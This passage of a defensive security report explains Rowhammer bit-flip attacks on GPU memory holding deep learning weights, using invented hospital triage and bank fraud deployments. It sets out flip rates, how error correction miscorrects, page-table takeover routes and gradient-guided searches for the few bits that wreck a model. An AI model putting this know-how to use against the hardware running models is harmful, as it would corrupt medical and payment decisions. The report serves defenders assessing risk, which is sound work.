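# Memory-hardware attacks on deep learning systems in healthcare and finance: how they compare with software and model-level attacks, and which defences are realistic

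## How a deployed model runs, and the three places it can be attacked

Deep learning models are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use them to pick urgent scans out of a queue, and banks use them to score card payments for fraud. Many of these models run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once and have their own memory. A memory-hardware attack exploits the physical behaviour of that memory to change stored bits without writing to them. Researchers have known of the effect in the main memory of ordinary computers for more than a decade, but Hu, Brown and colleagues recount in *GDDRHammer* that it was first demonstrated on an NVIDIA graphics card only in 2025.

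How much memory-hardware attacks should worry a hospital or a bank depends on what else can go wrong. A stolen password, a driver flaw or a carefully altered input can lead to the same wrong answer, leak or outage. Comparing these routes requires knowing where the model is held while it runs and what protects it at each point.

### One prediction, from file to output

A trained model starts out as a file on disk. Most of the file is weights, the numbers the network learned in training. The basic unit of a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). A large network repeats this step millions of times, and the output of one layer becomes the input of the next. The file for a scan model with 25 million weights of four bytes each would take up about 100 megabytes.

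When the service starts, the serving software (the program that accepts requests and returns predictions) reads the model's weights from a file into the computer's main memory, then copies them into space that the graphics driver reserves on the card. The weights normally stay there until someone restarts the service, which may be weeks later, whereas a scan or a payment passes through in moments. A weight that changes on the card can therefore affect every later prediction, even though the file on disk remains intact.

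Running the trained model on a new input is called inference. The serving software first turns the request into numbers, for example by resizing an image or encoding the amount and merchant of a payment. It copies these numbers to the card and launches the GPU programs that do the arithmetic. The final layer produces one or more scores, which are copied back to main memory. The serving software compares each score with a threshold and passes the result to a radiology worklist or a payment system. People downstream see the flag or decision, but rarely the score and never the weights.

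*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how these jobs belong to different levels of trust on NVIDIA cards. Application code, including the serving software, runs at the lowest level and can reach the card only through the driver's interfaces. The driver runs in the host computer's privileged mode, allocates the card's memory and keeps processes apart. The card itself also contains trusted parts: a small management processor and a unit that translates and checks memory addresses. *GPUBreach* defines anyone who can do what the driver can do, such as read or write any part of the card's memory, as privileged on the GPU.

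### How the memory holds a weight

The weights sit in DRAM, the same basic kind of memory as a computer's main memory. Each cell holds one bit as electrical charge in a capacitor. The two main varieties in graphics cards are GDDR6, common in workstation cards, and HBM, common in large server cards.

A GDDR6 chip arranges its cells in 16 banks, each with thousands of rows. To read even one number, the chip has to open the whole row that contains it and copy that row into the bank's buffer. Opening a row is called an activation. The chip must close the row before it can open another in the same bank.

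The charge in memory cells leaks, so the memory controller (the circuit that sends commands to the chips) issues refresh commands that restore a few rows at a time. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDDR6 memory gets a refresh command at least every 1.9 microseconds, so that every row is refreshed within 32 milliseconds. This preserves the data as long as no cell loses too much charge between two refreshes. Rowhammer, the repeated activation of neighbouring rows, can make cells leak too fast for refreshing to keep up. Error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that the memory system uses to repair or detect errors, catches some of the damage.

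This physical layout does not depend on whose data a row contains, so one program's weights can lie next to another program's scratch data. Hu and colleagues start from the observation that operating systems separate programs by giving them separate address spaces, which are software abstractions and do not describe which cells are neighbours in the chip.

### What keeps programs apart

The separation depends on page tables. Each program uses its own addresses, and a page table records which physical block of memory, or page, each address refers to. If two programs share no pages, neither can refer to the other's data, let alone change it.

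Graphics cards work the same way. Each process on an NVIDIA card has its own page tables, and Lin and colleagues note in *GPUBreach* that these tables sit in the card's own memory. The tables that keep processes separate are therefore stored in the same kind of memory cells as the weights. Allocations normally use 2-megabyte pages, so the invented scan model would occupy about 50 of them. Each table entry holds a physical page number and a few flags, such as whether the program may write to the page and whether the page is on the card or in the host's main memory.

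The card also reads inputs from the host's main memory and writes outputs back to it, using direct memory access so that the central processor does not have to copy each byte. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach in this way. According to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*, Linux enables the unit by default, and a device that tries to reach a page outside its permitted range then causes a fault. Administrators can also choose a passthrough mode, which switches off the remapping that enforces this limit, or disable the unit altogether. AMD recommends passthrough for its Instinct accelerators and advises against disabling the unit. Administrators therefore need to check which mode a server uses, not just whether it has an IOMMU. Even in the strictest mode, some host memory must stay open to the card because the driver and the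 card exchange data there.

Accounts form another boundary. An ordinary account on a Linux machine can run its own programs and open its own files. Root, the account with full control, can read any file, replace the driver, swap the model and delete the logs. Gaining root access from an ordinary account without permission is called privilege escalation. The attacks in *GPUBreach*, *GPUThor* and *GDDRHammer* start from an ordinary account that is allowed to use the GPU, which is enough to run code on the card. Hu and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no physical access to the machine.

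### Three classes of attack, three kinds of harm

Attacks are easiest to classify by what they exploit. A memory-hardware attack exploits the physical behaviour of memory and can work even if every program on the machine is free of bugs. A software or system-level attack exploits flaws or misconfiguration in programs, drivers, containers (packaged programs that share one operating system), accounts or supply chains. A model-level attack uses the model's inputs, queries or training data while the hardware and software work as designed.

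*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard reference on model-level attacks. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning and leaves attacks on the platform beneath a model to traditional cybersecurity. Memory attacks fit awkwardly into this division because they come in through the platform but can change a model's weights, which looks like tampering with the model. The taxonomy lists control of the model's parameters among an attacker's capabilities, but the routes it describes are planted triggers and malicious training updates. This report therefore treats memory attacks as a separate class.

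Some attacks could fit more than one category, so this report classifies them by where the failure lies. An intruder who overwrites the model file changes the model, but the attack is system-level because the weakness was in the file permissions or the account. Slipping false examples into the training data is a model-level attack because no computer has malfunctioned. Vassilev and colleagues also count malicious code that a supplier adds to a model as model poisoning. This report groups it with software and system-level attacks because both the failure and the defence lie in the supply chain.

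An attacker may poison training data months before the model reaches a hospital, whereas the memory attacks considered here target a model that is already running.

Vassilev and colleagues sort harm into the usual three categories of security violation. A privacy compromise discloses restricted information, such as patient or customer data or the model's own weights. An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong results that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown prevents timely and reliable use of the service. In practice, it helps to extend integrity violations to cover a model that has become useless but still returns answers, whether or not the attacker cared what those answers were, because the people who receive them may go on acting on them.

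Any of the three classes of attack can cause any of the three harms. In the table below, the memory examples come from the two papers by Lin and colleagues, and the model-level examples come from Vassilev and colleagues. The software examples are ordinary intrusions.

| | Data disclosed | Results altered | Service stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-hardware | A corrupted page table opens another program's memory | A bit flip changes a weight | An error that ECC cannot repair halts the card |
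| Software or system-level | An intruder copies scans with a stolen administrator account | An intruder replaces the model file | An intruder encrypts the disk |
| Model-level | Repeated queries indicate whether a person's record was in the training data | A slightly altered input gets the wrong label | Costly inputs tie up the model |

A hospital that finds its model giving wrong answers therefore cannot tell from the answers alone whether an attack caused them or, if so, which class of attack it was.

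### Two invented deployments

The two deployments below are hypothetical. I assumed the staff, the machines and the payment flow, but the regulatory facts about triage software and the documentation on sharing GPUs are real.

The **scan-triage model** is a vendor's product that runs on one workstation with a GDDR6 graphics card in a radiology department. It examines chest X-rays for a collapsed lung and flags likely cases so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The workstation is meant to run only the vendor's software, and its only legitimate users are the hospital's administrators and the vendor's support engineers. They can run other code on it, as can anyone who takes over one of their accounts or exploits an unpatched program. An outsider who wants to attack the memory must first break in, and by then may have easier ways to do harm.

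The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a device category for such tools that limits what they may do. Under FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the software notifies clinicians that an urgent image awaits review. It does not mark a location in the image or remove any case from the reading queue, and the standard of care remains the default for every patient. One chest X-ray device, whose clearance summary Innolitics reproduces, can raise a study's priority in the worklist but cannot lower it.

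So a wrong output does not normally prevent a human from reading the scan, but it causes delays. The FDA lists the possible harms: a missed finding can delay a patient's care, a false alarm can push back other patients' images, and a device failure can leave results late, absent or wrong. A delay may be serious for a patient with a collapsed lung, though how serious depends on the length of the queue.

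Radiologists would notice a flood of false alarms within a shift. Missing alarms are harder to spot, since most scans get no flag on a normal day and an afternoon without any might not seem unusual. The radiologist who reaches the scan an hour late will see the collapsed lung, but may have no reason to ask why the software did not flag it. Unless the hospital compares flags with final reports, the fault could last for weeks. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology AI, including triage software, from premarket review. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the limits of postmarket monitoring among the agency's reasons.

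**The card-fraud model.** A bank runs its fraud model on a GPU cluster that several teams share. Some of the GPUs use GDDR6 memory and others use HBM. Kubernetes, software that places containers on machines, assigns the work. Data scientists, engineers on other projects and a few contractors can all start jobs that run GPU code, using ordinary accounts. Anyone who could do this in the hospital would be an intruder, but at the bank it could be a colleague or someone who has stolen a colleague's password.

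To save money, the bank uses time-slicing, in which several jobs take turns on one card. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, this provides no memory or fault isolation between the shares. NVIDIA's alternative, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), divides a card into partitions that the hardware isolates from one another, but older cards do not support it. With time-slicing, one job still cannot simply read another's data, because each process has its own page tables, but there is no hardware partition behind those tables. Even without an attack, a container that takes more memory than expected can affect the others on the card, as Kubernetes' *time slicing* warns.

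In this example, the model scores each payment before the bank decides whether to approve it. A score that is too low lets a fraudulent payment through, and one that is too high blocks an honest customer. The score alone decides most payments, with no human review like a radiologist's, so a fault can affect thousands of them before anyone checks.

The bank notices wrongly declined payments within minutes or hours, as the approval rate drops and customers start to call. Fraud that the model lets through stays hidden until cardholders read their statements and dispute the charges, often weeks later, and the bank could mistake a modest rise for a new tactic among fraudsters. Even an engineer who suspects the shared GPU would have trouble tracing the cause, because NVIDIA's standard metrics exporter cannot tie its readings to individual containers when time-slicing is on.

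## Check whether the memory can be made to flip bits

A memory attack works only if the attacker can flip bits in the target's memory. Researchers have done this on some graphics cards, but on others every access pattern they tried has failed. Published flip rates also go out of date quickly. Between July 2025 and August 2026, better attacks raised the highest rate reported for one workstation card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, from 16 flips per gigabyte to about 114,000.

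### Why a busy row damages its neighbours

The rows in a DRAM chip are too close together to be fully isolated from one another. Each time the chip activates a row, a little charge leaks from cells in the neighbouring rows. One activation does no harm, because the next refresh restores the charge. But a program that makes the chip activate the same row thousands of times before that refresh can drain a weak neighbouring cell until the chip reads the wrong value. The refresh then preserves the error, because it reads the row and writes back the values it read.

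Researchers call the repeatedly accessed row the aggressor and the row whose bits flip the victim. The attacker needs access only to the aggressor. Page tables do not prevent the attack, because the program accesses only its own memory and so passes every permission check.

The attacker has to flip a bit within the 32 milliseconds between two refreshes of a row. On the four cards that Lin and colleagues tested for *GPUThor*, the weakest cells flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, reached roughly 17,000 activations of an aggressor row per refresh window. That was barely enough, and only a handful of cells flipped. *GPUThor* reaches up to 110,000 and flips many cells that the first attack could not.

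The number of flips also depends on the data in the rows. GPUThor tested four combinations of values in the aggressor and victim rows, and one combination caused more than half of the flips. A published flip rate shows how weak the memory is, but an attack on a particular model may flip fewer bits because the model's weights differ from the test values.

### Why Target Row Refresh does not stop it

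From DDR4 onwards, memory makers built a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR) into their chips. TRR samples the rows that a program activates often and gives the neighbouring rows an extra refresh, which restores their lost charge before a bit can flip.

TRR can track only a limited number of rows, so an attacker can push the real aggressor out of the tracker by activating many decoy rows as well. This slows the attack, because the chip can perform only so many activations between refreshes, and each one used on a decoy leaves one fewer for the aggressor. The early attacks on graphics cards divided their activations about equally among all the rows, so most went to decoys.

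Blacksmith, a 2022 attack on DDR4, a type of ordinary computer memory, had already got past TRR while activating the aggressors more often than the decoys. Nobody had managed this on a graphics card, partly because the card merges repeated requests for the same row into a single activation. Lin and colleagues found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that TRR on these cards probably acts far less often than earlier researchers had assumed, which leaves more time for this uneven hammering.

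TRR still limits the attack, but only at a level far above what a weak cell can survive. When the team increased the aggressor's share of the activations beyond a certain point, the flips became rarer and then stopped. They attribute this to TRR always refreshing a victim row once its neighbours' activations pass some threshold. Manufacturers do not publish how TRR works, and an operator cannot look up how well the version in a given card performs.

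### What the attacker needs

The attacker only needs permission to run an ordinary program in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU code, on the GPU whose memory holds the target. Administrator rights and physical access are unnecessary. None of these attacks works by sending a scan or a payment to the model, because an input doesn't give the sender enough control over which memory rows the GPU activates.

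The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that a downloaded model, or a package that a training script pulls in, also runs on the card. A hospital workstation can therefore run untrusted code even if all its users are trusted.

The attack also takes skill, since the attacker has to work out which data lie next to each other in chips whose layout the makers keep secret. Published code is making this easier. The exploit code for GPUBreach is already public, and the GPUThor team plans to release its own, on 15 November 2026 according to The Next Web. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reported no known use of Rowhammer by real attackers, but a bank planning for the next few years should assume that a competent insider will have published code to work from.

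### How many bits flip

Lin and colleagues compiled the published rates in *GPUThor*. The table shows them for cards with ECC off and ends with one figure for ordinary computer memory.

| Attack | Memory | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 758 |
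| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000, GDDR6 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000, GDDR6 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500, GDDR6 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, GDDR6 | 72,768 |
| Blacksmith (2022) | DDR4 in ordinary computers | up to about 550,000 |

GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer matter mainly because they used a few flips to take control of the whole machine. Their flip rates are less certain than the table suggests. For example, TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives 129 flips per memory bank for GDDRHammer on what it calls an RTX 6000, whereas the GPUThor paper gives 94.8 on the A6000.

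GPUThor's headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips than before also needs care, because it compares the new attack on the A5000 with the old attack on the A6000. When the team ran both attacks on the same cards, the gain was still very large, ranging from 143 times on the A5000 to 2,602 times on the A6000. The A5000's memory was weaker to begin with, and the old attack had already found 658 flips in four of its banks, against about 20 in four banks of each of the other cards.

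The figures per gigabyte are also extrapolated from four banks on each card, which the team hammered for 24 hours per bank. Those banks cover half a gigabyte of the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte of the others. The team report results for only one card of each model. They identified the maker of the memory chips only for the A6000 (Samsung), because the other three cards were in cloud machines that hid this information. Another A5000 with different chips might be more or less vulnerable.

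At 114,000 flips per gigabyte, about one bit in 75,000 can be flipped. The invented scan-triage model, with its 100 megabytes of weights, would contain roughly 11,000 such bits if it ran on memory like the A6000's with ECC off, compared with one or two at the GPUHammer rate. Flipping a bit requires control of a neighbouring row, so an attacker could not flip all 11,000 at will, but they would have far more to choose from than in 2025.

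The team also saw flips come quickly, at about one per second on the A5000 with the most effective test values. With ECC off, the search for a usable flip had been the slowest part of a page-table attack. The whole attack took almost 22 hours on the A6000 with the old hammering method. With the new method, it took about a minute on all four cards.

The host computer's main memory has the same weakness, and the weights pass through it on their way to the card. DDR4 is no safer than the graphics memory in the table. The newer DDR5 adds error correction inside each chip, but Lin and colleagues cite two attacks that still flip bits in it, including Phoenix (Meyer, Jattke and colleagues, 2026). They also cite ECC.fail (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which carried out Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC memory. ECC in main memory therefore gives a server some protection, but the operator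 still has to check who can run code on it.

### How ECC repairs a flip, and how it can make one worse

NVIDIA recommended error-correcting code as protection after the first attack. The code on these cards corrects one flipped bit in a protected word and detects two. A simplified version shows why three flips are dangerous.

Suppose a memory stored every bit as four copies, so that the only valid patterns were 0000 and 1111. If one copy of a stored 0 flips, the pattern becomes 0001. That is one change away from 0000 and three away from 1111, so the circuit restores 0000. If two copies flip, the result is 0011, which is equally far from both valid patterns, so the circuit can't correct the error and reports it as uncorrectable. If three copies flip, the result is 0111, which is one change away from 1111. The circuit then flips the last copy, returns 1111 and logs a successful correction,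 although all four copies are now wrong.

Real memory uses far fewer extra bits, which it computes from overlapping groups of data bits. Any two valid patterns still differ in at least four places, so three flips can leave a word one flip from the wrong valid pattern. Engineers call the result silent data corruption because the program carries on with bad data and receives no error.

NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code that its cards use. From the errors they provoked, Lin and colleagues infer that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. Correcting every single flip and detecting every double flip in 16 bytes takes nine check bits, one more than a byte holds, so either some double flips escape detection or the real layout is more complicated. The 16-byte word is still a useful unit for estimates because it fits the pattern of errors that the team saw.

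With ECC on, single flips hardly matter, and the danger depends on how often several fall in the same word. Suppose n flips are scattered at random over N words. They form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in N chance of sharing a word, so the expected number of words with two flips is

n² / 2N.

The four A5000 banks hold 16.8 million words of 16 bytes and produced 94,389 flips with ECC off. The formula gives 94,389² / (2 × 16,777,216), or about 266 words with two flips. Lin and colleagues found 306. Part of the excess is because the flips were unevenly spread across the banks. The worst bank had 31,797, compared with an average of 23,597, and allowing for that raises the prediction to at least 276. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance. On the A6000, the formula predicts 49 such words, and the team found 53.

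So double flips need no special technique beyond producing many single flips, and their number grows with the square of the flip rate. At GDDRHammer's 758 flips per gigabyte, the formula gives 0.004 double-flip words per gigabyte, or about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one on the whole 48-gigabyte card. At GPUThor's rate on the same card, it gives nearly 100 per gigabyte.

This explains why the advice changed. In a July 2025 security notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA told customers that researchers had shown ECC to mitigate the problem. That advice was sound at the time. Sims reported that ECC could only slow GDDRHammer down, but Lin and colleagues say ECC stopped every attack on graphics cards before their own, and the arithmetic supports their claim.

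Triple flips are much rarer. By the same reasoning, the expected number of words with three flips is n³/6N², which is about 0.5 for the four A5000 banks and 0.03 for the four A6000 banks. With ECC off, the team found two on the A5000 and none on the other three cards. The excess on the A5000 might be luck, or weak cells might cluster slightly, but there are too few cases to tell.

### What GPUThor did with ECC switched on

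The counts with ECC off suggest the errors ECC would have to handle. To see how ECC performed in practice, the team turned it on and hammered four banks of their A6000 again. They could not do this on the other three cards, which were rented, because the cloud provider did not let customers enable ECC.

The team recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The 94 errors average 23.5 per bank in a day of hammering, or about one an hour. The Hacker News gives a lower rate of 11 in a day on one bank, or about one every two hours. The 53 double flips found with ECC off average about 13 per bank, between those two figures, so the ECC-off count gives only a rough idea of how the card behaves with ECC on. The team estimates one uncorrectable error every 20 minutes for the A5000, but nobody has measured it.

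On cards of this generation, one uncorrectable error stops every job on the card, including those of other users, and the card stays unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues took a repair time of 0.3 hours from a study of cloud machines. If the attacker causes a crash about 1.02 hours after each repair, the machine is down for 0.3 out of every 1.32 hours, which gives the paper's 22.7% loss of availability, or about five and a half hours a day. This figure assumes that the attacker's own job, which also stops in each crash, always gets back onto the card as soon as it is repaired. It would not hold if the scheduler refused to restart the job after the second crash.

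Uncorrectable errors also have a longer-lasting effect. After each one, the card retires the damaged row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, so at the ninth error the card flags itself as faulty and eligible for replacement. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours. An administrator who does not know about Rowhammer might return the card to the supplier and then run the attacker's next job on the replacement.

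**Root access.** The team also gained root on the host from an ordinary account, with ECC enabled, by corrupting the card's page tables. They had two ways of doing this, each requiring different conditions.

One route used the silent corruption. Because the card reported a successful correction, the attacking program kept running long enough to finish the takeover, even with the IOMMU on. But this route depended on a single triple flip found in four banks, which was lucky if the independence estimate is roughly right.

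The other route used detected errors, which are far more common. Of the 94, 26 fell in places where they could corrupt a page table usefully. Detection did not prevent the attack because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running work after it detects an uncorrectable error, and the program can still use the corrupted table during that time. This was too short for the method that gets past the IOMMU, so the route worked only with the IOMMU off. It also assumed that the attacker already knew where the operating system stores the record of the program's privileges.

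The IOMMU condition may offer little reassurance in practice. AMD says Linux enables the IOMMU by default, but the team says it is commonly disabled on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

Both routes needed preparation. Finding a usable set of weak cells without crashing the card took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The demonstration also assumed that the attacker had sole use of the card, which makes it easier to predict where the driver will place data. That assumption fits a hospital workstation after a break-in better than the bank's time-sliced cards, where other jobs disturb the layout. However, a shared card may be idle over a weekend, and an insider who can start jobs can wait until then.

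### What the news reports got wrong

An operator is likely to read about GPUThor first in the press, which has mixed up the results with and without ECC. The team showed that the attack gave root with ECC enabled only on the A6000, but The Next Web reports this for all four cards. The 387 double and two triple flips are the totals for the four cards with ECC off, but the same article presents them as occurring with ECC on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) makes a similar mistake about the two triple flips.

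By contrast, Enoch Root, writing for Kaspersky in September 2026, understates the attacks. He calls them unsuccessful because the researchers had not managed to execute code of their choice, although the paper reports root access on the A6000. The Hacker News correctly identifies the A6000 as the card on which root access was gained.

Nobody has shown that an attacker can take over a machine with an A4000 while ECC is on, or that ECC withstands the attack on that card, which the team never had the chance to test. With ECC off, they found 13 double flips and no triple flips in its four banks. Crashes therefore look likely under a determined attack, while a silent attack looks difficult. A hospital could reasonably plan on that basis, provided it treats this as an estimate.

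### Memory that did not flip

The team also tried GPUThor on several other cards and saw no flips. These included the RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), the A30 (HBM2), and newer GDDR6 cards, namely the L4, the L40 and NVIDIA's Ada-generation workstation cards. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also reports no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e cards under the same patterns.

These results are good news for the bank's HBM machines, but failing to find flips is weaker evidence than finding them. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of memory on each card, using patterns they had worked out on cards with a different TRR. They leave open whether the cards without flips are secure or just need a more sophisticated attack. They suggest that some GDDR6X chips may be protected by a newer defence, Refresh Management, which gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes when a program activates rows heavily.

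A test that finds few bit flips can make a vulnerable card look nearly sound. On the A4500, the 2025 method found 19 flips in four banks, and the 2026 method found 18,756. HBM is not inherently immune either, since Olgun and colleagues studied Rowhammer experimentally in HBM2 chips in 2023.

Even a card's generation doesn't reliably predict whether its memory can be made to flip bits. Two of the listed cards that showed no flips, the A10 and the RTX 3080 Mobile, use the same GPU designs as the vulnerable cards, though their memory chips, or the TRR inside them, may differ. Sims lists NVIDIA's Ada generation among those that GDDRHammer affects, but says researchers had demonstrated flips only on the A6000 and the consumer RTX 3060, which both belong to the older Ampere generation.

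The Next Web, citing another outlet, warns that the takeover could still work on the A100, a server card with HBM. The underlying passage in the GPUThor paper is about error correction. The A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the job that caused it, so one user's attack need not crash everyone else's work, but its ECC would miscorrect a triple flip just as the A6000's does. An attacker would first have to produce a triple flip on an A100, and the paper reports no flips on any HBM card. The Next Web also counts GDDR7, the newest graphics memory, among the types that did not flip, but the paper's list contains no card with GDDR7.

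All the graphics-card attacks in the table used NVIDIA hardware. AMD's security bulletin *GPUHammer* states that AMD supports ECC for GDDR6 and that ECC will report or repair the corruption. The bulletin responds to the 2025 attack, when only single flips were a concern. It gives no flip rates for AMD cards, so their owners have no comparable measurements.

### Questions to answer about a card

OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for research, advised its members after GPUThor to list their GPU models and memory types, and to start with shared systems and GDDR6 cards. It also warned that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem. For a single card, the operator needs to answer these questions:

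1. What is the exact model, and which type of memory does it have? "An NVIDIA workstation card" is too vague, because the A5000 flipped readily and the L40 did not flip at all. If the system reveals who made the memory chips, that is worth recording too.
2. Has anyone tested this model, with which attack, and with ECC on or off? A clean result from 2025 says little about the attacks of 2026.
3. Is ECC on now, and who can turn it off? On a rented card the customer may have no control over it.
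4. Is the host's IOMMU on and actually restricting what the card can reach?
5. Who can run code on the card, counting contractors, support engineers and the authors of downloaded packages?
6. If one uncorrectable error occurs, does the card stop every job or only the one that triggered it?

The hospital can send most of these questions to the vendor of the scan-triage model in one email. Suppose the vendor replies that the workstation has an RTX A4000 with ECC off and the IOMMU on. That type of card is susceptible to bit flips, and with ECC off nothing corrects them, so turning ECC on is worth discussing with the vendor at once. An attacker would still need to gain access to the workstation first.

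The bank has more work to do because the answers differ between machines. Its GDDR6 cards should come first in the inventory because they run jobs from several teams and, if they are Ampere workstation cards, closely match the hardware in the published attacks. The HBM cards can wait a little, with a note to check them again when someone publishes a new test.

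## Work out what a flipped bit does to the model

Most bits in a model can flip without measurable effect. A few can each make the model useless if flipped alone, and flipping a small, carefully chosen set can change one answer while leaving the rest almost intact. The likely outcome depends on the number format of the weights and on how much the attacker knows about the model.

### The same flip in two number formats

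Many models on graphics cards store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16), which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, five bits give the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the other ten, the mantissa, give its digits. For ordinary values,

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − 15).

The weight 0.5 equals 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Other bits matter far less:

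| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5005 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

Flipping the top bit multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 65,536, and most trained weights are much smaller than 1. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinite or NaN ("not a number"). The top bit is already 1 in weights of 2 or more, so flipping it shrinks them. An attacker who wants a huge weight therefore needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1, and some weak cells flip only from 1 to 0.

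Ordinary 32-bit numbers, like those in the invented scan-triage model, have eight exponent bits. So does bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format common in language models. In both formats, the same flip multiplies a small weight by 2¹²⁸, so a weight of 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, close to the largest number either format can hold.

Eight-bit integers behave differently. To save memory and time, developers often quantize a model: they replace each weight with a whole number from −128 to 127 and store one step size for the whole layer. The usual encoding, two's complement, gives

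weight = step × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀),

where each b is one bit. One flip moves the weight by at most 128 steps. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.5, a step is 0.5/127, or about 0.004, and a weight of 0.25 can at worst become about −0.25. That is a serious error in one weight, but the result is no larger than other weights the layer already uses.

### How one huge weight spreads

Suppose one unit of the network, a neuron, receives an input of 0.2 through a weight of 0.5. The product, 0.1, is a small term in a long sum. If the flip changes the weight to 32,768, the product becomes about 6,554, and the neuron's output is roughly that number whatever its other inputs are. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies this output by its own weight, so one with a weight of 0.03 adds about 197 to its sum, when it might normally add a few hundredths. After several layers, the final scores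 depend mostly on the corrupted weight, and the model tends to give almost every image the same answer.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped bits one at a time in software in 19 image-recognition models with 32-bit weights, and retested the model after each flip. Every model had at least one weight where a single flip destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy. In most models, a single flip in nearly half of the weights could destroy more than 10%. For the largest models, that share is estimated from 20,000 sampled weights. The team did not limit these tests to bits that could flip in a real memory chip.

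Only about half of the weights are dangerous, because many networks replace a neuron's output with zero whenever its sum is negative. A huge positive weight produces a huge output, but a huge negative one usually just makes the output zero. When Hong and colleagues used a function that lets negative values through, the share of dangerous weights in a small digit-recognition model rose from 50% to 99%. Capping each neuron's output at 6 cut the share in AlexNet, an older image model, from 47% to 3%. Both results fit the explanation that oversized outputs carry the damage through the network.

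### How an attacker finds the damaging bits

A quantized model has no single bit like this for a random flip to hit. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a common image model, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Their search then found 13 bits, out of 93 million, whose flips cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 possible labels.

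The search runs offline on a copy of the model, with a small batch of sample images. It uses the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and the gradient, which tells how quickly the loss changes as each weight changes. For a small change,

rise in loss ≈ gradient × change in the weight.

This estimate ranks the high bits of sensitive weights highest. It is only rough, because a flip is not a small change, so the search also tests its candidates. In each layer, it flips the top-ranked bit, measures the loss and restores the bit. It then keeps the one flip that did the most harm across all layers and repeats the search on the damaged model, because each flip changes which bit will do the most harm next.

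Larger models were no safer. ResNet-50 needed 11 flips, and AlexNet needed 17. The location of the flips can also matter. In VGG16, another image model, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to chance among ten labels, while 20 in the last layer left it at 85%. An early error passes through more layers and has more chances to grow. In ResNet models, however, which have shortcuts between layers, the chosen bits were spread more evenly.

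All these flips were simulated, and the search could pick bits that no real memory would flip. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) used physical Rowhammer flips to attack 8-bit models in the main memory of real computers. Its search considered only bits that the machine's weak cells could flip. It also accounted for memory layout, because if two target bits share a page of the model's data, there may be no physical page where both can flip. Across 12 image and speech model architectures, 2 to 24 flips reduced the model to random guessing, and the flipping itself took minutes.

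Flipping only the chosen bits mattered more than the team expected. Extra flips reduced the damage, so an attacker could not rely on hammering memory indiscriminately.

Both searches need the exact weights of the victim model, though not its training data. Yao and colleagues argue that this is realistic because many services run public pre-trained models. Their attacker could also read the weight file, and the bank's contractors might be able to do the same if the file permissions are loose. A vendor's private triage model is harder to copy, but anyone who has broken into the workstation may be able to read it from the disk.

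### Real flips on a graphics card

In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues tested four of the bit flips they found on an RTX A6000 against five well-known image models with FP16 weights. The flips were physical and all went from 0 to 1, and ECC was off.

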